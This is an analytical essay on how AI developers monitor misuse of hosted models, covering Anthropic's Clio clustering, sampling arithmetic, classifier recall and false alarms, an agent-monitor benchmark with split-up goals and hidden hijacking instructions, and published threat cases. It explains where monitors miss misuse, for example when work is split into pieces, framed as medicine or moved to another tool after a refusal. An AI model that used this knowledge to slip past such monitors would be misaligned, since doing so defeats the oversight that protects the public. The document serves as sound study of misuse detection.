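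However, people who want the strongest model still have to use a hosted one, where their use can be monitored. The essay acknowledges that attackers may keep using closed models for as long as these are clearly more capable, at least for some tasks. Anthropic's cases offer considerable support for this. The chikungunya operator went to considerable trouble to regain access to Claude. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Stolen keys to AI services also have a resale value in established criminal markets, which they would be unlikely to have if free models worked just as well.

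This argument is strong for misuse that needs the best available model, but weak for romance scams or routine phishing, where an older model may be good enough. Even for demanding work, it is weaker than it seems. An actor who depends on Claude has to use it in one of the ways listed in the coverage table, and that way may be poorly monitored. The chikungunya scientists, for example, used a hosted model through a channel that kept almost nothing of what they wrote.

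The advantage of hosted models is also temporary. Anthropic has identified covert campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories to train their own models on Claude's answers, and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Its research found that training a model this way can help it gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject, and the safeguards do not carry over. Several of these laboratories publish their models' parameters. A task that required a monitored service when a developer made its claim may no longer require one a year later, so both the claim and the estimate of coverage need a date.

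## Reading privacy-preserving usage analysis

Where a developer keeps conversations, it can study them in bulk as well as look for individual offenders. Anthropic does the bulk analysis with Clio, a system in which Claude models read conversations and report only what large groups of conversations have in common. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described the system in a December 2024 paper, *Clio*, which is unusually open about what such an analysis can miss.

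### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, usually random. For each conversation, it records several attributes, which the paper calls facets. Ordinary software can count the turns, but a small language model has to work out the user's overall request, which it states in at most two sentences.

Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters, k, by putting each one into the cluster whose average is closest. For a large sample, k can be many thousands.

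A stronger model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that it can write a title that fits only the first group. Models then group the clusters under broader headings and repeat the process until a few dozen headings remain at the top. Analysts can browse the result as a map or a tree.

One example in the paper comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user wanted a caption for a short video about why local businesses should use video marketing. Clio placed the request in a cluster about social media captions, then under social media content, and at the top level under digital marketing. A reader who sees only the top level learns that people use chatbots for marketing, but not that they use them to write captions.

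Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that writes the summaries is told to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Clio then discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that describes the remaining clusters is also told to omit private information, and another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals some. Anthropic also counts information about small groups, such as a business with 15 employees, as private.

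### What the accuracy tests measured

To test whether Clio's clusters match what people talk about, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84 percent on a second set of 19,488 conversations about subjects such as making illegal drugs and dangerous do-it-yourself medicine. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which may also have made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

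The categories in both test sets were large, averaging roughly a thousand conversations each. The scores are good evidence that Clio can measure how often common subjects come up, but they don't show how it handles a subject that comes up five times.

Staff also compared Clio's summaries with 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety software. The summaries were accurate for 93 percent of the random conversations and 98 percent of the flagged ones. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests. It usually kept the more harmful ones, which is preferable when looking for misuse.

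To audit Clio's privacy protections, Anthropic had a model rate how much private information remained at each stage of an analysis of 5,000 real conversations (the paper's list of its runs gives 25,000). About 10 percent of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. These results support Anthropic's claim that Clio protects users' privacy, but they don't show whether any of those users were misusing Claude.

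### How rare misuse drops out

Suppose that people have 100 million conversations with a model, 20 of which involve a serious kind of misuse, and that an analyst draws 1 million conversations at random. These are invented figures, apart from the sample size, which is the one Anthropic used for its general picture of Claude use. Each conversation has a 1 percent chance of being drawn, so:

expected misuse conversations in the sample = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2

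chance of at least one = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

About four times out of five, the sample contains no misuse, so even a perfect reader would find none. The analyst would need a sample of about 14 million to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 20.

One conversation would not show up in the published results anyway, because clusters below a minimum size are removed. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one small enough to remove. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2026), Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues analysed only tasks that appeared at least 15 times in their data. If the analyst in the example used a minimum of 15, a kind of misuse would have to occur about 1,500 times among the 100 million conversations for the analyst to expect 15 cases in the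 sample. With a minimum of 50, it would have to occur 5,000 times.

Misuse can also go unnoticed in a large cluster, because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster. If five requests for help with dangerous work on viruses end up among 995 ordinary questions about virology, the 50 summaries that the model reads before naming the cluster will include at least one of the five less than a quarter of the time. Even then, the model's instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the group, so the published total would count the five requests as virology.

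The summaries lose information too. "The user asked for help finding a person's address" may describe both a stalker looking for a woman's home and a user who wants to send an old friend a birthday card. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish a user's intent and may miss misuse spread across several requests to different models.

Stronger privacy protection makes isolated cases even harder to see. *Urania* (2025) describes a system similar to Clio that offers differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record can barely change the published result. To achieve this, the system describes groups of conversations only with keywords that several of them share. A single terrible conversation can therefore barely affect the result, so a developer that wants to find it has to look in some other way.

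Anthropic's general analysis also covered only one week in October 2024 and only the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. It left out business customers and people using Claude through the programming interface (API), so it had several of the gaps listed in the coverage table. Anthropic sampled whole conversations at random, so a two-line exchange was as likely to be selected as a persistent 200-turn attempt at misuse. For a separate comparison of languages, it sampled Claude's answers instead, which gives long conversations more weight.

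Tamkin and colleagues rightly conclude that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and that it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

Privacy-preserving usage analysis is much better at finding common misuse than rare misuse. If one conversation in a thousand involved an easily recognised kind of misuse, a sample of a million would contain about a thousand of them, more than enough to form a cluster. When Anthropic ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection in which many users were testing what chatbots would do, it found a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. So if misuse was not removed before the analysis and no such cluster appears, that is fairly good evidence that open misuse of that kind was not common on the routes sampled.

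### What Anthropic's safety runs add

Anthropic's enforcement staff can use a version of Clio with fewer privacy protections than the one that produces public statistics. For these safety runs, Anthropic switches off two of the four privacy layers: the minimum cluster size and the final check of the descriptions. A small number of authorised employees can trace the results back to individual accounts. The runs also cover some API traffic, but exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

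In one safety run, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic but from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that looks at one conversation at a time would have had nothing to flag. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the free service, and removed them.

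Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt. Anthropic doesn't usually ban users for a single breach of its rule against such content, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts, which turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that a search for identical text would have missed, but Clio grouped their requests because they had similar meanings.

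These cases are evidence that Clio raises recall, at least for coordinated misuse. But Clio detected these operations because of their volume. Anthropic does not publish its values for k, because they could reveal how much coordinated activity can occur before Clio is likely to show it as a separate cluster. Some operations are therefore too small for Clio to pick out, even in a safety run, where no rule removes small clusters.

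Staff are more likely to find misuse if they narrow the data first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations that related even loosely to American politics, and ran Clio on those. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid. In the earlier example, suppose a model had first searched all 100 million conversations for virology and selected a million that included all 20 cases of misuse. The analyst would then have had all 20 to examine, instead of an expected 0.2.

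Such a search can be affordable. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, or, at the same rate, 100 million for about $49,000. Reviewing the results would add staff costs. Still, when a developer of Anthropic's size bases a claim about a rare and serious harm on a 1 percent sample, readers can fairly ask why it did not search everything it had kept.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. It took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in the autumn of 2024 and had a Claude model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. It then compared the average rating of each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so clusters with higher ratings tended to have a larger share of flagged conversations.

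The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their monsters could do. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60 percent of the conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31 percent in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

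The 31 percent does not measure the classifiers' recall, because some of the role-play may have been harmless. Claude may also have refused harmful requests that the classifiers missed. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic treated the model's ratings as the correct answer, after finding that they agreed well with human ratings of 200 conversations. Misuse that both the classifiers and the rating model miss would not appear as a disagreement, so this method cannot find it.

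Anthropic's safety researchers have since worked on a related technique for monitoring computer use, where Claude operates a computer by itself. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a system that summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. They call it early research.

### Usage analyses in 2025 and 2026

The published analyses now cover many more kinds of use than the first one did. The main source has been the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what work people do with Claude. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic examined business use of its API for the first time. Appel and colleagues used a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records for the January 2026 edition. The March 2026 edition covered both services again, for one week in February.

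In June 2026, Anthropic replaced these week-long samples with continuous daily sampling. This matters for misuse because a three-day campaign can fall entirely outside a sampled week. Anthropic also added Claude Code and Cowork, products in which Claude can work on a task for hours without help. But the API figures include only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so they leave out use through cloud partners. Another Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

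OpenAI's main analyses are limited to individual users. Its 2025 study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, drew on 1.5 million conversations when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The study left out business and education accounts, users under 18 and anyone who had not logged in, according to the United Nations University article *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extends the record to September 2026, but excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding product. OpenAI publishes separate data on organisations.

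None of this is a published misuse rate. The Economic Index and OpenAI's data on individuals sort conversations by task, topic or purpose. Since June, the Economic Index has also sorted them into more than 30 kinds of output, including explanations, recipes and email drafts. A phishing message would probably be counted as an email draft. The lack of a fraud category in these statistics reflects how the researchers chose their categories, so it isn't evidence that no fraud occurred.

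The closest figure to a misuse rate comes from a Stanford University study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). Shao, Zhao and colleagues used Clio to examine 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April 25 to May 9, 2026. Before sharing the results, Anthropic removed the conversations that violated its usage policies, which were "fewer than 5%" of the total.

The study's figure of less than 5 percent can't establish what share of conversations with Claude involve misuse, because it counts only breaches that Anthropic recognised, by a method the study does not describe, and only in the consumer chat service. It also does not distinguish explicit stories from attempted fraud. The figure is only an upper limit on what Anthropic removed, which could have been about 13,000 conversations or a few dozen. Estimating actual misuse from such a figure would require correcting for both the misuse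 that the detector missed and the harmless conversations that it flagged.

The rest of the study cannot settle the matter either, because Shao and colleagues calculated all their results after the removal. If no misuse appears in their clusters, the main reason is that Anthropic had already removed what it recognised. Any misuse it missed is still in the data, but the study sorts users' requests into only 185 basic clusters, with an average of about 1,350 conversations in each.

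## Estimating how much monitored misuse is detected

Recall is the share of misuse on monitored routes that is recognised, so dividing the number of recognised cases by recall gives the total. Nobody can observe recall directly, because the total includes cases that nobody noticed. Developers and outsiders can estimate recall from planted test cases, attacks by independent testers, human review of traffic that the software did not flag, and misuse that comes to light later.

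### Planted cases and outside tests

In a planted test, staff collect conversations they already know to be misuse, run them through the monitor and count how many it flags. OpenAI reported such a test in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model. Its monitor flagged 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 81.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases. Some cases came from real traffic that looked borderline or high-risk, and others came from OpenAI's investigators. OpenAI wrote the rest to cover behaviour it had not seen in real use.

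OpenAI could include a real conversation only if someone or something had already found it, so the test favours kinds of misuse that the company knows how to find. The synthetic cases cover more, but only what their writers could imagine. But OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, and its monitor may do better on crude, everyday misuse. Recall in real traffic could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures.

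The card also gives separate results for users' prompts and the model's answers. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7 percent of cases from the prompts and 89.7 percent from the answers. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check caught it, the two checks together missed 5.2 percent of cases. That is about four times the 1.3 percent they would have missed if they failed independently (12.3 percent of 10.3 percent). In cybersecurity, checking the answers alone caught 81.0 percent, and adding the prompts raised this by barely half a point. The checks apparently tend to miss the same cases, so multiplying the miss rates of a system's layers can overstate its recall.

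Outsiders can run planted tests too. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service with prepared messages and conversations about topics such as romance scams and recruiting people to move stolen money. The service caught 88.6 percent of the harmful cases in English. Across all languages tested, it caught 93.6 percent of overt cases but 88.2 percent of subtle ones, and it did better on single messages than on conversations.

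The choice of test cases can matter more than the choice of monitor. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, used its own requests to test OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 percent. The monitor for Sol's family of models had flagged 94.8 percent of OpenAI's biology cases. Sol's 66.2 percent and the monitor's 94.8 percent would give readers very different views of the safeguards, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. SecureBio counted refusals by the model as well as blocks, and OpenAI may permit some of the requests that SecureBio would refuse. SecureBio also noted that the answers Sol did give varied considerably in risk.

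Other outside testers try to defeat the safeguards. Four private organisations attacked Astra with more information than an ordinary user has, including feedback on which stage had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to beat, but it doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many real users try as hard as a paid expert. Testers may also be unable to check the system the public will use. OpenAI reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a weakness in the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 but couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

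A recall figure applies only to the model and safeguards tested. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher who had planned work on adapting bird flu to mammals over several weeks and thousands of messages. All the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic places in its weakest class of models. Anthropic had put less strict safeguards on its older models because they could give less help. High recall on its best-guarded model would therefore be a poor guide to how likely Anthropic was to notice this researcher.

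These percentages also don't account for human review, so true recall is lower if reviewers clear some of the misuse that the software flags.

### Reading what the software passed

Planted cases cannot reveal a kind of misuse that nobody thought to plant. A developer can look for such misuse by having people read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag. Staff should mix in some flagged conversations and hide which are which, because a reviewer who knows that the software cleared a conversation may be inclined to clear it too.

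Sampling unflagged conversations works well for common misuse. If one conversation in 1,000 is a scam and the software flags half of them, a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations should contain about five scams.

Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations works badly when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are misuse and the software flags 80 of them. The other 20 are among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, or about one in 500,000. Even if staff took on the enormous job of reading 100,000 unflagged conversations, they would find no misuse about 82 percent of the time and might conclude that recall was perfect. If they found one case, they would estimate that the software had missed about 100 and that recall was 44 percent, when it was actually 80 percent.

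Reviewers can improve their chances of finding unflagged misuse by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold or that concern a sensitive subject. They then have to give each of these conversations less weight in the estimate, and they may still miss misuse that looks like something else. A model can do the first reading, as one did when Anthropic searched its contractors' transcripts, but then people never see the misuse that the model fails to recognise. In their accounts of misuse monitoring, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe constructed test sets but no review of random unflagged traffic.

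When police, a victim or another company identifies an offender, the developer can also look for that person's accounts and check whether it had already noticed them. OpenAI, for example, found a second account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge shooter after the attack. If outsiders uncover 20 cases on monitored routes and the developer had already caught 12, a simple estimate of its recall is 60 percent.

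The estimate assumes that outsiders are no more likely to find the cases that the developer caught than the ones it missed. But careless offenders are easier for everyone to find. Suppose that 80 careless and 20 careful people misuse a model. The developer catches three-quarters of the careless and a tenth of the careful, 62 in all, so its true recall is 62 percent. Outsiders find 20 of the careless and one of the careful. The developer will have caught about 15 of those 21, so the estimated recall is about 72 percent. The method also leaves out misuse that never leads to a visible crime or complaint.

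### Why most flags are false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Take the same 10 million conversations, with one case of misuse in every 100,000, and a classifier that catches 80 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations:

misuse flagged = 100 × 0.8 = 80

harmless conversations flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

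share of flags that are real = 80 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 0.8 percent

A reviewer would have to read about 126 flagged conversations to find each case of misuse. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, describes a general limit that applies to both software and human judgement. For half of all flags to be correct, recall divided by the false-alarm rate must be at least as large as the ratio of harmless cases to harmful ones. In this example that ratio is 99,999 to 1, but the classifier's recall is only 800 times its false-alarm rate. At 80 percent recall, it would have to raise no more than one false alarm in about 125,000 harmless conversations for half of its flags to be correct.

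*PIDS-Bench* (2026) measured the same effect in detectors that look for hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. When one item in ten was an attack, 89 percent of the alerts from the better of two detectors were correct. This fell to 43 percent when one item in 100 was an attack and to 7 percent when one in 1,000 was, even though the detector was equally good in all three cases.

The share of a monitor's alerts that are correct also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it sees. A detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) wrongly flagged 12 percent of ordinary runs but 39 percent of harmless runs chosen to resemble attacks. If attacks made up 2 percent of all runs, about 12 percent of its alerts would be correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 4 percent when they all resembled attacks. A monitor for biological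 misuse sees harmless traffic that resembles misuse whenever a vaccine laboratory uses the model.

Developers can respond by raising the threshold, so that the software flags only the conversations that look most suspicious. It then produces fewer false alarms but also misses more misuse. The table shows an invented example in which staff have time to read 1,000 flagged conversations.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
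|---|---|---|
| Misuse flagged, out of 100 cases | 80 | 50 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.8 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Misuse among the 1,000 flags that staff read | 8 | 48 |

The low threshold gives the software better recall, but the developer catches much less misuse overall, because reviewers never reach most of the real cases it flags. A sensible developer would choose the high threshold and accept that half of the misuse is never flagged. Companies that filter spam have moved toward the same choice. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) notes that false alarms count as far more serious than misses in working filters, because most messages are legitimate. The most robust filter in that study wrongly flagged only 0.82 percent of legitimate messages. At that rate, a misuse monitor would raise about 82,000 false alarms in 10 million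 conversations.

Narrowing the search by subject can reduce the trade-off. OpenAI's monitor first uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, then sends only those to a slower model that judges how dangerous they are. Suppose that 1 percent of the 10 million conversations concern biology and that these include all 100 cases of misuse. One in 1,000 biology conversations is then misuse, and with the same recall and false-alarm rate, 44 percent of flags are real. But harmless conversations about biology are harder to tell from misuse than harmless conversations about cooking. If the false-alarm rate for biology conversations is 1 percent, only about 7 percent of flags are real.

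OpenAI also looks at accounts, and those that cross a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. Several weak signals from one account can add up to a strong one, unless the user spreads the work over many accounts. OpenAI includes this tactic in its description of the threat.

Automatic blocking can tolerate many more false alarms than human investigation, because nobody has to read each one. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic verified that the new version still generally stopped harmful and dual-use research queries, but it did not publish a miss rate. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again accepted a wider safety margin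 against hacking, even though this blocks some harmless work.

A classifier that blocks requests broadly may prevent a great deal of misuse without adding much to observed misuse. If it blocks nearly everyone who asks about viruses, staff learn almost nothing about a person from a block. A developer could truthfully report that its classifier blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests while identifying only a few of the people who make them.

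### The Oxford benchmark

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a common test for monitors that watch AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. It compares 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. In some of the harmful transcripts, a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a hijacker hid an instruction in material the agent read.

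The researchers measured recall with false alarms limited to under 10 percent of harmless transcripts. Most monitors caught between 78 and 96 percent of the split-up goals. The low figure came from a monitor that saw only the agent's current message, and the high figure from one that read the whole conversation so far. This is encouraging for developers that keep enough context to monitor whole conversations.

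But the monitor that caught 96 percent did little better than chance at telling hijacked transcripts from harmless ones. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's actions instead of everyone's messages taken together, it caught more than 99 percent of the hijackings and still caught 94 percent of the split-up goals. A monitor with excellent recall on one threat can be nearly useless against another, even when given the same material. A developer that publishes recall for biology and cybersecurity has not shown how well it detects fraud.

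Part of the apparent success came from badly timed flags. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. On split-up goals, even the best monitor's first flag fell in that window in only half of the harmful transcripts, mostly because it came too early, often in response to preparatory steps that were harmless by themselves. Ordinary recall counts an early flag as a success, but a reviewer who opened the conversation at that point might see nothing wrong and close the case.

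Pramod and colleagues think that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, because no list of harmful goals can be complete and a real adversary can always be more inventive than a fixed set of test cases. They write that good results suggest a monitor will catch unintentional rule violations, but don't show how well it would handle someone deliberately trying to evade it. The transcripts are also artificial, since a single model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools.

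The 10 percent limit on false alarms is another reason for caution. It is reasonable for comparing monitors, but in the earlier example of 10 million conversations, a 10 percent rate would produce a million false alarms. Even with 96 percent recall, only about one flag in 10,000 would be actual misuse. A developer that wanted staff to read every flag would need a far stricter threshold, and the benchmark's recall figures would no longer apply.

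### Misuse in plain sight

Monitoring can also fail when the developer has the full conversation and the software works as intended. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two researchers who used Claude for state-supported work on venoms and toxins. One built an atlas of toxic peptides, short protein-like molecules, from several groups of venomous animals, and then a system to generate improved versions. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But along with molecules that relieve pain, the atlas included paralysing ones derived from export-controlled toxins.

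The other researcher used Claude to redesign a range of toxins by computer, again describing the work mostly in medical terms. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of these vague.

Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this through, which Anthropic says was "by design". Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices from learning how to make known biological weapons, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 because the researchers had broken its rules by using Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not assert that either researcher intended harm.

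Whether the classifier failed depends on what counts as biological misuse. Suppose a test set contains 100 cases, ten of them like these two, and the classifier catches none of those ten but 90 percent of the rest. Recall is 81 percent if the testers count the ten as misuse and 90 percent if they leave them out. Developers may define misuse differently. OpenAI, for example, says its monitor restricts help with improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. Recall figures from two companies are comparable only if both used the same definition.

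In a 30-day sweep, Anthropic started by identifying Claude users at institutions of hostile states rather than by searching for dangerous content. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential, so the total is not a count of weapons projects or even of biological misuse cases.

The sweep could find work that the classifier had been built to let through, so it usefully supplements classifier flags. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 35 efforts caused serious concern or how many of those its classifier had already flagged. Those two numbers would have given a rough estimate of recall. The sweep could not find people if Anthropic had not noticed their connection to such an institution.

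### Detection and skill

Average recall weights every case of misuse equally. But the people most able to cause severe harm are also likely to be better at hiding it, and a few of them can account for most of the danger. Suppose that 95 careless people and five careful experts misuse a model, and that monitoring catches 85 percent of the careless people and 10 percent of the experts. Average recall is about 81 percent. If each expert can do 100 times as much harm as a careless user, about 78 percent of the potential harm comes from people the monitoring missed.

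Anthropic's experience supports the assumption that more skilled actors are detected less often. It says that openly stated malicious intent often means an actor is not very sophisticated, and that more sophisticated ones make their work look beneficial. Some people may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed that their research was basic or defensive. Such a scientist could use an AI model sincerely and give a reviewer no sign of bad faith.

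In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine of ten overtly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into pieces. In another case, someone buying goods for Russian government and defence customers used Claude for mundane tasks: price quotations, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic eventually caught both, so these individual cases cannot show how steeply detection falls as misuse becomes subtler. *SITO* found a gap of only about five points between overt and subtle cases, but nobody in that test adjusted their messages in response to what the service caught.

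*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on a product OpenAI released in 2025, makes the same objection to the 84 percent OpenAI reported for its monitor on a test set. It points out that sophisticated users may well get past the monitor more often than this figure suggests.

The best reply is that capable actors also make mistakes, and that they have to reveal something to get useful help. Anyone who wants an AI model to write a progress report on a research programme has to give it a good deal of information about the programme. The toxin researcher kept the names of the agents vague but still disclosed that the work served a national programme, and Anthropic argues that such inadvertent disclosures give defenders valuable information. Anthropic also caught a Russian espionage group whose AI tools automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Because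 the group used AI at every stage of its operations, it left evidence of every stage with an AI company. A French-speaking member of a criminal data-theft ring ran a large system for harvesting passwords and keys, but exposed the address of one of its servers.

The longer a careful person uses a model, the more chances they have to make a revealing mistake. If each session has an independent 1 percent chance of such a mistake, someone who uses the model for 200 sessions has an 87 percent chance of making at least one. Someone who needs only five sessions has a 5 percent chance. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, whereas a reseller's customer obtained a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. For the misuse to be detected, the mistake must also remain in the records and reach someone who understands it.

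The reply is therefore strongest for large operations that depend on a model for months, and much weaker for an expert who needs help with one difficult step. The mistakes described in threat reports don't show how often such experts are caught, because experts who made no mistakes don't appear in the reports. A developer could get closer to an answer by having specialists write test cases designed to escape detection, and publishing recall on those cases separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card breaks down recall by subject and by prompt or answer, but has no separate figure for skilled users who are trying to avoid detection.

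## Judging what published case studies show

One sound case study refutes the claim that nobody uses a model for a given purpose, and it can also show how the misuse worked. But even a large number of published cases doesn't show how common misuse is, because the developer chose which ones to publish, and readers don't know how many cases it found or how many it missed.

The reliability of a case study depends on the evidence for each part of it. The developer has logs of what the user asked and what the model answered. Investigators may also find the results in public, where outsiders can check them. For other details, they often rely on the user's own account, and users can boast or be mistaken. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, whose operators seemed from their own messages to be working on hundreds of targets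 at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

Influence operations are easier to check than scams, because at least some of what the operators produce usually appears in public.

### An operation that went ahead after a refusal

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped writing.

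At the end of the month, the user returned for help polishing a status report on a campaign against Takaichi that covered most of the same themes. According to the report, the operators had launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found it in small quantities on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. The memes posted with it did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI concluded that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

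If the user had polished the status report with another tool, OpenAI's record of the campaign would have ended with the refusal, and the company might reasonably have thought it had prevented an influence operation. The case looks like displacement, in which misuse moves from a well-guarded model to one that is weaker, less guarded or unmonitored. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI could not confirm that the operators used them. It is also unclear from the case whether the refusal made the campaign slower or cruder.

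The evidence is strongest for the request and the refusal, which OpenAI saw directly. It is also good for the campaign, since the rare hashtag appeared where and when one would expect from the user's report. It is weaker for the scale of the wider programme, which the user called "cyber special operations". The user described 300 operators in a single province, more than 100 tactics and activity on over 300 foreign platforms, but officials reporting to their superiors have reason to exaggerate such numbers.

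Public reporting supported some of the user's claims. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs that operators had spread to harass a dissident, Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported a rumour of his death in 2023. Other claims concerned events that left no public trace. For example, the user claimed that operators disguised as US immigration officials had visited a dissident who apparently lived in the United States.

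### How developers judge the audience

OpenAI found almost no audience for the campaign against Takaichi. By late November, none of the YouTube videos it checked had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI warned that its evidence was probably incomplete, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The user also reported low engagement for the wider programme, with fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (about 0.3 percent) receiving over 300 shares or comments.

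OpenAI and Anthropic usually summarise such findings with the Breakout Scale. Nimmo proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) so that investigators could compare operations that were still running. He has since co-written threat reports for OpenAI.

| Level | What puts an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the first community | Fake grassroots posts praising a Kenyan minister |
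| 2 | Spread between communities on one platform, or several platforms without such spread | About 70 fake news sites that a French advertising agency ran |
| 3 | Spread between communities on several platforms | The sham research institute that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the content | Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
| 5 | High-profile individuals amplify it | A celebrity or political candidate who repeats the message |
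| 6 | A policy response, or a call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 |

The levels measure how many barriers a message has crossed, not how many people saw it. In February 2026, OpenAI assigned the top of level three to a network linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda brand with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. OpenAI gave a higher rating, the low end of level four, to an operation that defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The operation's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news outlets in Argentina had apparently published some of its articles.

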